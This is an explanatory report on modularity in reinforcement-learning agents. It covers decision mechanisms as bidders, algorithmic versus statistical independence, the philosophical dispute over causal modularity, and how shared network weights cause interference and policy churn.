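# Independent decision mechanisms in reinforcement-learning agents: what modularity requires

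## How a policy is made of separate decision mechanisms

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent may play a board game, steer a robot or pick the advertisement on a web page. At each step it needs to rate the available actions against one another, and this rating can be viewed as a set of functions, one per action. Here, an agent is modular if learning can change one of those functions without changing the others. Some agents are not modular, and lose earlier steps that were already right while learning a new last step for a familiar task.

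### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The surroundings then move to a new state. A run from a starting state to an ending state is an episode. What the agent has to maximise is the return, the total of the rewards still to come, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

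$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which maps a state to an action or to a probability for each action. An action's Q-value, or action value, is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. A Q-value therefore depends on later decisions as well as the present one.

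The agent can keep its probabilities or Q-values in a lookup table when the problem is small, but in a large problem it computes them with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The agent then learns by changing the weights. Most methods do this with a gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast some quantity would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly.

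This report refers throughout to policy-gradient and temporal-difference learning. Policy-gradient learning represents the policy directly and moves its weights a small step in the direction that raises the expected return. Temporal-difference learning moves an estimated value towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In its simplest form, it can therefore learn from a single step, without what *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls "complete trajectories". *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that value-based methods define the policy implicitly, through the value function, so an agent that learns values has no separate policy to train.

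### Bids and a selection rule

The standard formal model of such problems, the Markov decision process, treats the policy as one function from states to actions. That is too coarse for asking whether two decisions are independent, since the model has only one object where the question needs several. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a finer description under the name "societal decision-making". An agent with $N$ possible actions becomes a society of $N$ members, each responsible for one action. Member $k$ has a function $\psi^k$ that takes in the state $s$ and outputs a number, its bid. A fixed procedure $S$, the selection rule, turns all the bids into one chosen action:

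$$b^k = \psi^k(s) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, N, \qquad a = S(b^1, \dots, b^N)$$

Only the functions $\psi^k$ learn. Learning does not change the selection rule, which the programmer wrote, or the effect of each action, which the environment determines. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) calls a function that computes a bid a decision mechanism.

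Every policy over a finite list of actions fits this form. The $k$-th function can output the probability that the policy gives to action $k$, and the selection rule can draw an action with those probabilities. This only redescribes the same agent, so it is no evidence that the $N$ functions are separate in any deeper sense. They might be columns of a table, $N$ networks with nothing in common, or $N$ outputs of a single network that share nearly all their weights.

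In a policy-gradient agent, the bids are the action probabilities and the selection rule is random sampling. If three actions have bids of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the agent takes the first about two times in three. In a value-based agent, the bids are estimated Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest bid except when it explores alternatives. A common version takes the highest bid with probability 0.9 and a random action otherwise. The selection rule can also be an auction, which a later section covers.

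For policy-gradient agents, the line between the bids and the selection rule is less clear than it looks in the formula. A network usually produces a raw score for each action, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the probabilities above. If the first score rises to 3, the other two probabilities drop to about 0.11 and 0.04, although their raw scores haven't changed. If the bid is the probability, as Chang and colleagues define it in the 2021 paper, then each bid depends on the raw scores of all the actions. One could instead count the raw score as the bid and make the division part of the selection rule. At one point in their experiments, they come close to this second reading by building an agent with a separate network for each raw score. The choice doesn't change what the agent does, but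 it affects how separate its mechanisms appear.

A decision mechanism also outputs a bid in every state. The mechanism for action C must bid high in states where C is correct and low in all others. "Changing C" nearly always means changing that mechanism's bids in some states while keeping them the same in others.

### Three things that researchers call modules

The smallest unit called a module is the decision mechanism for a single action, and Chang and colleagues' formal theory is about modules of this size.

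The word can also mean a sub-policy, a part of the agent that controls behaviour over several steps. A warehouse robot might have one sub-policy for reaching a shelf, another for gripping a box and a third for carrying the box back. Usually one of them is in control at a time, and the agent must decide when to switch. The bidding scheme extends to sub-policies. Chang and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that a member can offer to perform either a literal action or an "option", the field's term for a skill that runs over several steps. The function that bids for a skill is then distinct from the skill itself, and either could be independent of its neighbours while the other is not.

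Modularity can also mean having one module for each reward or goal. The same robot might have one module that rates each movement by progress towards the shelf and another that rates it by the danger of a collision. Both modules rate the same movements at every step, so the selection rule has to reconcile their ratings, for example by adding them. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Techniques via Modularity* (Wixson, 1991) described an architecture in which each module learns to solve one subgoal of a task. Such modules overlap with sub-policies, since a subgoal that the agent must reach before moving on is also a phase of the task.

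A result about one of these units may not apply to the others. For example, an agent can have two entirely separate goal modules, each of which uses a single set of weights to rate all actions. That agent is modular by goal but not by action. The later sections therefore specify which kind of module they discuss. By 2021, researchers had done much empirical work on modular designs in the hope that modularity would make learning systems more flexible. Chang and colleagues wrote that year that nobody had yet tested how far the heuristics in those designs make the parts independently modifiable.

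### A task that changes in its last step

The rest of the discussion uses a small example in which an agent has to get through three rooms in a row. Each room has doors A, B, C and D. Only A is unlocked in the first room, only B in the second and only C in the third. Trying a locked door leaves the agent where it is. Opening the unlocked door in the third room ends the episode with a reward of 1, and no other action earns a reward.

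With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has solved the task has these Q-values, rounded to two places:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First room | **0.81** | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Second room | 0.81 | **0.90** | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Third room | 0.90 | 0.90 | **1.00** | 0.90 |

Each column is one decision mechanism, and each row is the set of bids that the selection rule receives in one room. A wrong door still has a fairly high value because choosing it wastes only one step.

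Suppose door C in the third room is now locked and door D opens instead, so the solution becomes A, then B, then D. Once the agent has learned this, only two of the twelve entries in its table should differ. In the third room, C should fall to 0.90 and D should rise to 1.00. The columns for A and B should end up unchanged. In a conference talk on the 2021 paper, Kaushik, Levine and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a burrito shop whose meat supply goes bad. The cook should switch to tofu at the last step, and whoever heats the tortillas should carry on as before.

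Chang and colleagues ran a slightly different version as an experiment. Their task has six doors, and the state records both the room and the key lying in it, which always fits the correct door. After the change, door B leads to a third room that holds the key to D, a state the agent never met in training. This adds a new row to the table and leaves the old third row unchanged, so an agent with a lookup table would have nothing to unlearn about C. But the new state has the same room number as the old one, so a neural network may carry over what it learned about C in that room.

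To change C and leave A and B alone, an agent has to find door D by exploring. Independence between mechanisms does not help with that, but it could protect the first two choices during the search. In the first room, the bid for A exceeds the other bids by only 0.08, so a disturbance of that size is enough to make the agent try other doors even though nothing in that room has changed.

The burrito shop example also makes it seem more obvious than it is that the agent should leave its bids for A and B unchanged during the search. Suppose the agent keeps opening C and, for the moment, earns nothing. By the definition of a Q-value, the true values of A and B under its present policy are then close to zero, because neither leads to a reward any more. An agent that lowers its bids for A and B at this point is estimating correctly, but it will have to reverse the whole correction as soon as it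 finds D. The agent cannot know in advance that the fault is confined to the last room. It has a record of an episode that ended badly, and credit assignment, a part of the learning algorithm, must turn that record into a separate correction for each mechanism.

The fix can spread in two ways. If the bids for A and C come from the same weights, lowering the bid for C also changes the bid for A, however precisely the correction targets C. Giving each action its own network removes that link. But if the learning algorithm computes every correction from one shared number, such as the total reward of the episode, a failure in the third room still lowers the bids for all three choices.

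For any agent, we still need to ask whether its decision mechanisms are independent now and whether learning keeps them independent. Two mechanisms are independent, roughly, if a complete description of one does not help shorten the description of the other.

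## What it means for two mechanisms to be independent

The most familiar kind of independence is statistical. Two random quantities, such as the rolls of two dice, are independent when learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Bids are the wrong quantities to compare when applying this definition to two decision mechanisms.

### Why the bids are the wrong thing to compare

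In the task with three rooms, suppose the agent is placed in a room at random and the columns for A and C are filled with numbers from two unrelated lists, so that the mechanisms have nothing in common. If each column holds three different numbers, the bid for A identifies the room the agent is in, which determines the bid for C. The bids are completely dependent, but only because both mechanisms read the same state.

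Comparing the bids within a single state has the opposite problem. A fixed mechanism always outputs the same bid in a given state, and a constant is statistically independent of everything, so even two exact copies of one mechanism would count as independent.

Independent outputs don't show that mechanisms are unrelated either. If two copies of a function read unrelated halves of a random image, their outputs are independent although the functions are identical. The same limit applies to experiments such as the one by Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?* They built a language model out of several modules and trained it to reduce the statistical mutual information between the last internal states of a general module and those of specialised ones. Mutual information is zero exactly when two random quantities are independent.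 Their estimate, computed over batches of input text, fell close to zero after about 50 training steps. This result concerns what the modules compute on those inputs, and their weights could still have a great deal in common, for instance if all the modules started from the same pretrained network.

Statistical independence is hard to apply directly to weights, because the weights of one trained agent are a single fixed list of numbers with no probabilities attached. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, illustrate the difficulty with two long, identical strings of digits. If each pair of matching digits is a separate draw from one distribution, the matches are strong evidence of dependence. If each whole string is a single draw, the matches are no evidence of dependence, because the distribution might produce that same pair every time,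 and two constants are independent. A trained network is like the second case, yet two identical networks plainly call for an explanation.

### Independence across many runs

We can use probabilities again when we consider a population of agents. Suppose someone trains the same kind of agent a thousand times, with different random starting weights and perhaps on different versions of the task. The weights of mechanisms A and C then vary from run to run, and we can ask whether A's weights in a given run help predict C's weights in that run.

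Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, made a version of this idea exact for data from several environments. Let each environment be a hospital, in which a patient's symptom $X$ causes a doctor's diagnosis $Y$, and let both be yes-or-no variables. The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that the order of the patients makes no difference to the probabilities, which statisticians call exchangeability. The second is that, for anyone who already knows the symptoms of the first $n$ patients, their diagnoses are no further help in predicting the symptom of the next patient. If both hold for an unlimited sequence of patients, there are two hidden random quantities, $\theta$ and $\psi$, such that

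$$P(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N) = \int\!\!\int \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, \psi)\, p(x_n \mid \theta)\, d\mu(\theta)\, d\nu(\psi)$$

Here $\theta$ sets how common the symptom is in a hospital, and $\psi$ sets how its doctors respond to the symptom. Each hospital has one value of each, shared by all its patients. The two values are drawn independently from separate distributions, $\mu$ and $\nu$, so knowing how common the symptom is in a hospital gives no information about how the doctors there diagnose it. Guo and colleagues prove the same result for any number of variables that each take finitely many values, with one hidden parameter per mechanism. They expect it to hold for continuous variables but have not proved it.

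The result depends on the hospitals differing. If all patients everywhere are independent draws from one distribution, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are fixed numbers, and they are independent only trivially, as constants always are. The method also needs many environments. In a simulation with two variables, Guo and colleagues took two samples from each environment and tried to tell whether $X$ caused $Y$ or the reverse. Their success rate approached 100% as they raised the number of environments from 100 to 4,000. For graphs with four variables, they generated 100,000 environments.

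The theorem is about observed data. Applying it to reinforcement learning requires an analogy that treats a training run as an environment and a mechanism's weights as its hidden parameter. This analogy quickly runs into problems. With enough exploration, an agent with a lookup table ends every run of the three-room task with the same twelve numbers, so nothing varies and the test cannot show whether the mechanisms are independent. If the task varies between runs, the weights of A and C may vary together just because both have to suit the same task. Even a result free of these problems would describe the training procedure and would not settle whether the mechanisms inside one particular agent are independent.

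### Measuring what two descriptions share

Janzing and Schölkopf do without probabilities. They treat each object as a string of zeros and ones and measure how much two strings have in common by how briefly a computer program can describe them. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. $K(x, y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints both $x$ and $y$. The algorithmic mutual information of the two strings is then

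$$I(x : y) \stackrel{+}{=} K(x) + K(y) - K(x, y)$$

The algorithmic mutual information $I(x:y)$ is the number of bits that a programmer saves by describing the strings $x$ and $y$ together instead of separately. The two strings are algorithmically independent when $I(x:y) \stackrel{+}{=} 0$. The plus sign over the equals sign means "up to a constant" that depends on the programming language but not on the strings.

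Suppose $x$ and $y$ each record 1,000 coin tosses. There are $2^{1000}$ possible strings of this length but fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by such a program. $K(x)$ and $K(y)$ are therefore almost certainly about 1,000 each. If the tosses are unrelated, printing both strings takes about 2,000 bits and the saving is zero. If the first 600 bits of $y$ copy the first 600 bits of $x$, the joint program needs those 600 bits only once, plus 400 more for each string, or about 1,400 bits in total.

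| | $K(x)$ | $K(y)$ | $K(x,y)$ | $I(x:y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated strings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Strings sharing 600 bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Both the opening bits of π | small | small | small | small |

(All values are approximate.)

The last row comes from an example by Janzing and Schölkopf in which two people, asked to write down 1,000 binary digits, write exactly the same ones. The digits are those of π, which a short program can print, so the two strings share little information even though they match perfectly. The match therefore doesn't prove that the two people conferred.

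Two decision mechanisms that bid 0.5 in every state are also independent by this definition, even though they are identical, because neither contains enough information to share. The solved three-room table is nearly as simple, since each of its twelve entries is a rounded power of 0.9 and a program of a few lines can print them all. Algorithmic independence is hard to satisfy only for mechanisms with long descriptions, such as networks with many thousands of weights.

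The statistical and algorithmic notions agree in one important case. When two long strings consist of pairs of symbols, each pair an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the expected algorithmic mutual information per symbol approaches the statistical mutual information. The two notions differ when the distribution itself takes many bits to describe. Two long samples drawn independently from the same complicated distribution have zero statistical mutual information, but their algorithmic mutual information is large because one can infer the distribution from either sample.

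Two mechanisms with separate weights could still share information if they trained in the same complicated environment, since each would contain a description of it. Whether that should count against their independence depends on what we take as given. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of two people's genomes, which share an enormous amount of information even if the people are unrelated, because both are human. Given a description of the human genome, most of that shared information drops out, and what remains may show that the two people are related. They therefore define mutual information relative to background knowledge, $I(x:y \mid z)$, where $z$ is information that both programs can use without it counting toward their length.

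Chang and colleagues assume that each of an agent's initial weights is independent of the others. A computer usually produces "random" weights with a fixed program that expands a short starting number, so strictly speaking, all the weights have a short common description. Chang and colleagues ignore any dependence this introduces by treating the generator's noise as background knowledge.

### Static modularity

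Chang and colleagues apply this measure to the parts of an agent. They represent each mechanism $f^k$ as a string, the source code of the function, which for a neural network has to include the weights. A system is statically modular if

$$I(f^k : f^j) \stackrel{+}{=} 0 \quad \text{for all } k \neq j$$

The definition is "static" because it applies to a system at one moment, with its mechanisms fixed. Mechanisms that share weights generally don't meet it, since the shared weights appear in the descriptions of both. Dynamic modularity extends the definition to agents that learn.

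The definition compares mechanisms only two at a time, so it can miss dependence among three or more. Let $x$ and $y$ be unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits, and let $z$ have a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Any two of the three strings are independent, but any two also determine the third, so all three together take only about 2,000 bits to describe, not 3,000. Three mechanisms with this relationship would pass the test for static modularity, even though changing one alone would break the relationship.

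The definition also requires independence only between the mechanisms for different actions, not between one mechanism's bids at different times. Suppose the solution to the three-room task were A, then B, then A again, and only the last step changed. The mechanism for A would have to lower its bid in the third room and keep it high in the first. Its independence from the other mechanisms would not help, since it makes both bids. Janzing and Schölkopf describe a similar problem in processes that follow one unchanging rule at every time step, where independence between the steps "fails spectacularly" because the mechanisms at different steps are the same mechanism.

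### Changing one mechanism and leaving the rest

Static modularity is a condition on descriptions, but the reason for wanting it is causal. Chang and colleagues trace it to the ideas of autonomy and invariance in the economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 work and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality. As Thomas (2025) summarises Pearl's theory in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, intervening on a variable means replacing the mechanism that sets it while holding the other mechanisms fixed. For example, retraining a hospital's doctors changes how they diagnose a symptom, but not how many of the hospital's patients have it.

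Machine learning researchers call the general form of this idea the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence" one another. Because the modules do not influence one another, changing one leaves the others unchanged, and because they do not inform one another, knowing one does not help describe the others.

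Janzing and Schölkopf connect the two claims with an example. A switch $X$ has two equally likely positions and moves a measurement $Y$ between two bell curves of equal width. In the causal order, the description has two unrelated parts, a fair coin for the switch and a bell curve whose centre depends on the switch. In the reverse order, the first part is a distribution of $Y$ with two humps, specified by their midpoint, separation and width. The second part is the probability of each switch position given $Y$, an S-shaped curve whose position and slope depend on the same three numbers. The two reverse parts therefore share information. If the S-shaped curve alone changes, the data no longer form two bell curves, and restoring them requires a matching change to the distribution of $Y$.

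Chang and colleagues write that if an agent's mechanisms are algorithmically independent, one can change without the others having to change to compensate. The converse does not hold. Suppose a programmer copies the network for action A into a separate file and uses the copy for action C. The two mechanisms now share all their information, which is as far from independent as two complex strings can be, but the programmer can still edit one file without changing the other. So an agent can fail static modularity even if its mechanisms can be changed separately. In this example, the mechanisms share information only because one was copied from the other. If they used the same stored weights, editing those weights would change both. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at how the agent works.

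### Whether causal systems have to be modular

Philosophers disagree about whether separately changeable mechanisms are a mark of causation in general. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) defended the causal Markov condition, which many methods of causal inference rely on. Under this condition, anyone who knows a variable's direct causes learns nothing more about it from other variables, except from its own effects. They argued that the condition is implicit in the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Their argument rests on a principle they call modularity, roughly that it is possible to intervene on one causal relation and leave the others intact.

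The philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied directly to the 1999 paper in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002), where she rejected both ideas and the connection between them. In *Modularity*, she lists Pearl, Hausman and Woodward among the many authors who take modularity to be a universal feature of causal systems, and argues that causality can exist without it. In her view, modularity generally fails.

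An ordinary lever would be an example of the disputed kind of system. If the handle's side is three times as long as the load's side, pushing the handle down 30 centimetres lifts the load 10 centimetres, and a 10-newton push holds up a 30-newton load. Both relations are causal, and both depend on where the pivot sits, so moving the pivot changes both, and there is no way to change only one.

A defender of modularity can answer that the position of the pivot is another variable. Each relation then takes that position as an input, and neither relation changes when the pivot moves. Janzing and Schölkopf build a similar answer into their theory. When the same complex rule produces two results from their causes, they postulate a further causal link to explain the similarity. They admit that deriving this from their own causal principle would be circular, so they adopt the independence of mechanisms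 as a first principle. This answer preserves modularity for the lever, but if any shared part can count as another cause, it is hard to see what a counterexample would look like.

In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) reconstructed their original argument after acknowledging that Cartwright had exposed gaps in it, though some of her criticisms did not persuade them. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, published the same year, they argued that violations of the condition would also violate a widely shared expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously.

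The argument from modularity remained in dispute after these repairs. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) argued that it is invalid and that its conclusion is much weaker than the causal Markov condition. One problem is that Hausman and Woodward state modularity in terms of pairs, as Chang and colleagues do for static modularity. The comment offers a reformulation that makes the argument valid, but expresses doubt that the result gives any substantially new insight. Cartwright (2007), in *From metaphysics to method*, also called the proof invalid, and argued that the kind of testability Hausman and Woodward want is easy to have without the rule.

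The universal claim matters less in reinforcement learning than in philosophy. Chang and colleagues treat modularity as a property that an agent may have or lack, and an agent whose mechanisms share weights is a working causal system that lacks it. The defender's answer about the pivot is also less useful here, because learning keeps changing the shared weights. This is a problem even if one treats those weights as another input, given which the remaining parts of two mechanisms may well be independent.

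### What compression can and cannot show

Nobody can test static modularity by calculating $K$, because no program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would itself be a description of the string in under a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

A file compressor offers a rough substitute. The length of a compressed file, plus the length of the program that unpacks it, is an upper limit on the complexity of the original. But mutual information is a difference between complexities, so replacing each complexity with an upper limit can make the result too high or too low.

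An ordinary compressor cannot shorten the first 1,000 bits of π, but given two copies, it can encode the second as a repeat of the first. Its output therefore suggests that the copies share about 1,000 bits of information. They actually share very few, because a short program can generate the whole sequence.

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Some networks have hidden units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Multiplying every weight and offset going into those units by 3, and dividing every weight coming out by 3, gives a new network that computes the same bids apart from rounding. A program of a few lines can turn one list of weights into the other, but a compressor that looks for repeated sequences would find little in common between the two lists.

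Janzing and Schölkopf point out that this is worse than the usual situation in statistics. A statistician who finds a strong correlation can reject independence at some level of confidence. Someone who finds a short program that computes $x$ from $y$ cannot conclude that the strings are algorithmically dependent, because an undiscovered short program may print $x$ without any input. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) mentions a further obstacle when the objects are probability distributions. Nobody ever knows the full distribution, so the postulate that its parts have separate descriptions is hard to test against data.

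Compression gives a firm result when the separate strings are known to be incompressible. If two strings come from coin tosses, their individual complexities are almost certainly close to their lengths, so any large saving from compressing them together reflects information they share. Initial weights from a physical source of noise would meet this condition, but trained weights would not, because training adds regularities that nobody has catalogued. For trained mechanisms, a compressor can show that two files share patterns of the kind it can detect, but not that they share nothing.

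Restricting the programs to a fixed amount of time and memory makes complexity computable, but Janzing and Schölkopf note that mutual information is then no longer symmetric, so $x$ may give more information about $y$ than $y$ gives about $x$. They also mention compression schemes that other researchers built to estimate the information shared by two genetic sequences. They wrote that further research was needed to determine whether such schemes work for causal inference.

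Even if we could calculate $K$ exactly, the constant in the definition would remain. It becomes negligible as strings grow without limit, but a real network is a single string of fixed length, and for a single pair of strings the choice of programming language can determine whether they count as independent. If we add a command to the language that prints the positions where the two unrelated 1,000-bit strings differ, each string alone still takes about 1,000 bits, but a very short program can now produce either one from the other, so they share about 1,000 bits. If we instead add a command that prints the common part of the two strings with 600 bits in common, each string takes 400 bits and the pair takes 800, so their mutual information falls to zero.

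The definition allows such a language, though nobody would choose it in practice. Janzing and Schölkopf accept that for fixed objects the threshold for calling two strings dependent varies with the context, and they do not specify it. Chang and colleagues say their theory holds only for strings of increasing length, and call for a formalism that allows meaningful statements about concrete strings on a particular machine. They infer independence from the structure of the learning algorithm and the assumption that the mechanisms started out independent, and never estimate $K$ for an agent.

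## How shared weights tie decisions together

Nobody can calculate exactly how much information two trained mechanisms share, but when both use the same stored weights, a short proof gives a lower limit. Most deep reinforcement-learning agents share weights in this way. A deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind researchers introduced to play Atari games, passes the screen image through several layers of weights and outputs one Q-value per action, which serves as that action's bid. Only the last layer has separate weights for each action, so all the bids depend on the same earlier layers. The mechanisms' descriptions therefore overlap even before training, and during training a correction to one bid usually changes the others.

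### The information in the shared layers

Write $w$ for the lower layers and $h^k$ for the output weights of action $k$, so that mechanism $f^k$ consists of $w$ and $h^k$. The proof needs one result from algorithmic information theory, which Chang and colleagues quote in their appendix. If one program processes a string $x$ and another processes a string $y$, the two outputs can share more information than $x$ and $y$ did only by the combined length of the two programs. Here both programs do the same simple job of copying out the lower layers. Run on $f^k$ and $f^j$, they output $w$ both times, so

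$$I(f^k : f^j) \stackrel{+}{\geq} I(w : w) \stackrel{+}{=} K(w)$$

The last step holds because a program that prints $w$ once needs only a few more bits to print it twice.

A Q-network of the size that Chang and colleagues used in their experiment with doors has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units each and six outputs. The hidden layers have 640 parameters, counting one offset per unit, and each output adds 21 of its own. Any two mechanisms therefore share 640 of the 661 parameters that each one uses. If every parameter starts with 20 random bits, they share about 12,800 of each mechanism's roughly 13,200 bits.

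The bound assumes that a short program can find the lower layers in each mechanism's source code, which is easy when the code lists the weights in order. If a programmer stored each mechanism's copy in a different scrambled form, the bound would shrink by the length of the instructions for unscrambling them. The bound also depends on $K(w)$ being large, which random starting weights guarantee before training. After training, $K(w)$ could be small only if the layers had developed a very short description.

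Chang and colleagues conclude that DQN and its variants lack static modularity, but that this is easy to fix in such methods by giving each action's Q-value its own network.

Mechanisms that share stored weights can sometimes still change separately, like the copied network described earlier. Suppose a programmer takes lower layers from an earlier task, freezes them, and trains only the output weights. The bound is as large as before, but updating the output weights for C does not change the bid for A. Whether an update for one decision disturbs another depends on which weights it changes and how much each bid depends on them.

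### How a correction to one bid moves another

Let $\theta$ be the list of all trainable weights and $q_k(s)$ the bid of mechanism $k$ in state $s$. The agent compares this bid with a target, as in temporal-difference learning. The error $\delta$ is the target minus the bid. A gradient step with step size $\alpha$ then changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla q_k(s)$$

Here $\nabla q_k(s)$ is the gradient of the bid. To find out what this does to mechanism $j$ in some state $s'$, multiply the change in each weight by the sensitivity of $q_j(s')$ to that weight and add up the results:

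$$\Delta q_j(s') \approx \nabla q_j(s') \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = \alpha\,\delta\;\nabla q_j(s') \cdot \nabla q_k(s)$$

The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. A weight adds to this sum only if both bids depend on it. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) uses the same approximation to explain why updating a network on one set of states changes its outputs on others.

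The smallest network that shows the effect has one shared weight $u$ and two output weights, $a$ for action A and $c$ for action C. With input 1, the bids are $q_A = a u$ and $q_C = c u$. All three weights start at 1, so both bids are 1. If the agent then learns that C is now worth nothing, the error for C is −1. The step size is 0.1.

| Weight | Gradient of A's bid | Gradient of C's bid | Product |
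|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The inner product is 1, so the predicted change in A's bid is 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1. The actual update matches this, since $u$ and $c$ fall to 0.9 while $a$ stays at 1, so A's bid becomes 0.9 and C's becomes 0.81. For C the formula gives 0.8, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the effect of two weights changing at once.

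The agent's experience contained nothing about A, but A's bid still fell about half as far as C's. If training on C continues without any on A, the weights $u$ and $c$ stay equal, so C's bid is always the square of A's. When C's bid has fallen to 0.25, A's has fallen to 0.5.

A fall in a bid is harmless if the competing bids fall with it. In the three-room task, A leads the other doors in the first room by 0.81 to 0.73. If all four bids there passed through one shared weight and that weight dropped by a tenth, every bid would drop by a tenth and A would stay in front. What matters for the agent's choice is the gap between A and a rival such as B, which changes by

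$$\Delta(q_A - q_B) \approx \alpha\,\delta\,(\nabla q_A - \nabla q_B) \cdot \nabla q_C$$

In a network with many shared weights, A and B usually depend on those weights in different proportions, so a correction aimed at C can narrow or close the gap between A and B.

### When the effect is zero or helpful

The inner product is zero when the two bids share no trainable weights, as in a lookup table or an agent with a separate network for each action. It can also be zero in a shared network if A's state and C's state activate entirely different hidden units. Many hidden units output zero for some inputs, and a unit that is inactive in a given state passes no gradient there, so correcting the bid in one state doesn't change the bid in the other. Contributions from different shared weights can also cancel. With two shared weights and output weights of (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for C, the products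 are 1 and −1, which add up to zero. The update itself can change the weights so that the products no longer cancel.

Whether the effect helps depends on which way A's bid needs to move. If it was also too high, the correction aimed at C brings it closer to its target. A network relies on this carry-over to guess the value of a screen it has never seen. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that some carry-over is necessary for good performance in large or randomly generated environments. The paper also notes that the trouble carry-over can cause is older than deep learning, since temporal-difference learning on another policy's data can fail to converge even with a linear function.

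Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, combined these two considerations in one number. They took the gradients of the two losses, the quantities that training tries to reduce, and defined interference as their inner product. For value estimates $V(x)$ and $V(y)$ in two states with errors $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$, this works out as

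$$\rho_{x,y} = \delta_x\,\delta_y\,\nabla V(x) \cdot \nabla V(y)$$

A positive value means that training on one state also reduces the error in the other, and a negative value means that it increases that error.

The measure $\rho$ misses the case that matters most in the three-room task, where the bid for A is already correct. The error for A is then zero, so $\rho$ is zero no matter what the network shares. In the small example, if 1 is the right value for A, $\rho$ is zero but A's bid still drops to 0.9. It therefore helps to look at the inner product of the outputs' gradients without the errors. Bengio and colleagues also tracked this quantity, because they found it more stable during training.

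### Measurements in temporal-difference learning

Bengio and colleagues wanted to know whether interference develops in the same way in reinforcement learning as in supervised learning, where a network trains on examples with known answers. They trained classifiers on two sets of small images, one of house numbers and one of objects and animals, and then turned the same images into a reinforcement-learning task. The agent first saw only an 8-by-8-pixel window in the centre of an image. It could then move the window or name one of ten classes, and the episode ended after a correct answer or 20 steps.

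For each network, they compared the inner product of the outputs' gradients with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training images and on new ones. Among the classifiers, networks with lower inner products had smaller gaps, with a correlation above 0.9. Among the value-based agents, lower inner products tended to go with larger gaps, and so with memorising, once there was enough training data. When they pooled the results from all training set sizes, however, this negative correlation was too weak to show a clear trend.

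They also trained networks on three Atari games, with ten runs each, and measured how an update on one moment of play changed the error at moments up to 30 steps before or after. When the network copied the values of an already trained agent, an update usually reduced the error at nearby moments, especially within ten steps. With Q-learning, a temporal-difference method whose targets come from the network's own estimates, the reduction was less than a tenth as large. With some optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, the error rose slightly instead.

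These figures suggest that Q-learning pushes a network towards something like a lookup table, which would favour independence. However, they are averages of changes in error, and an average near zero can also result from many helpful and harmful changes that cancel. Bengio and colleagues suspect that something like this is happening. Because the targets keep moving, two neighbouring states can easily have errors of opposite sign, and then an update that helps one harms the other. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of the games, the agents that scored worst combined strongly aligned outputs with frequent changes of sign between neighbouring states.

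Gradients are also a somewhat indirect way to measure interference. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares them with recording the squared errors before and after an update. Recording the errors needs only one forward pass through the network for each piece of experience, while the gradient method also needs a backward pass and is still only an approximation. In the paper's experiments, training networks to align their gradients also reduced interference less than using algorithms that lowered the directly measured quantity.

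### Policy churn

A small change in value can reverse a choice if two actions are nearly tied. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained two quite different value-based agents on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. After single updates, they checked whether the highest-valued action had changed in states drawn from the agent's stored experience. It had changed in about 9% of states for one agent, a variant of DQN, and in about 6% for the other.

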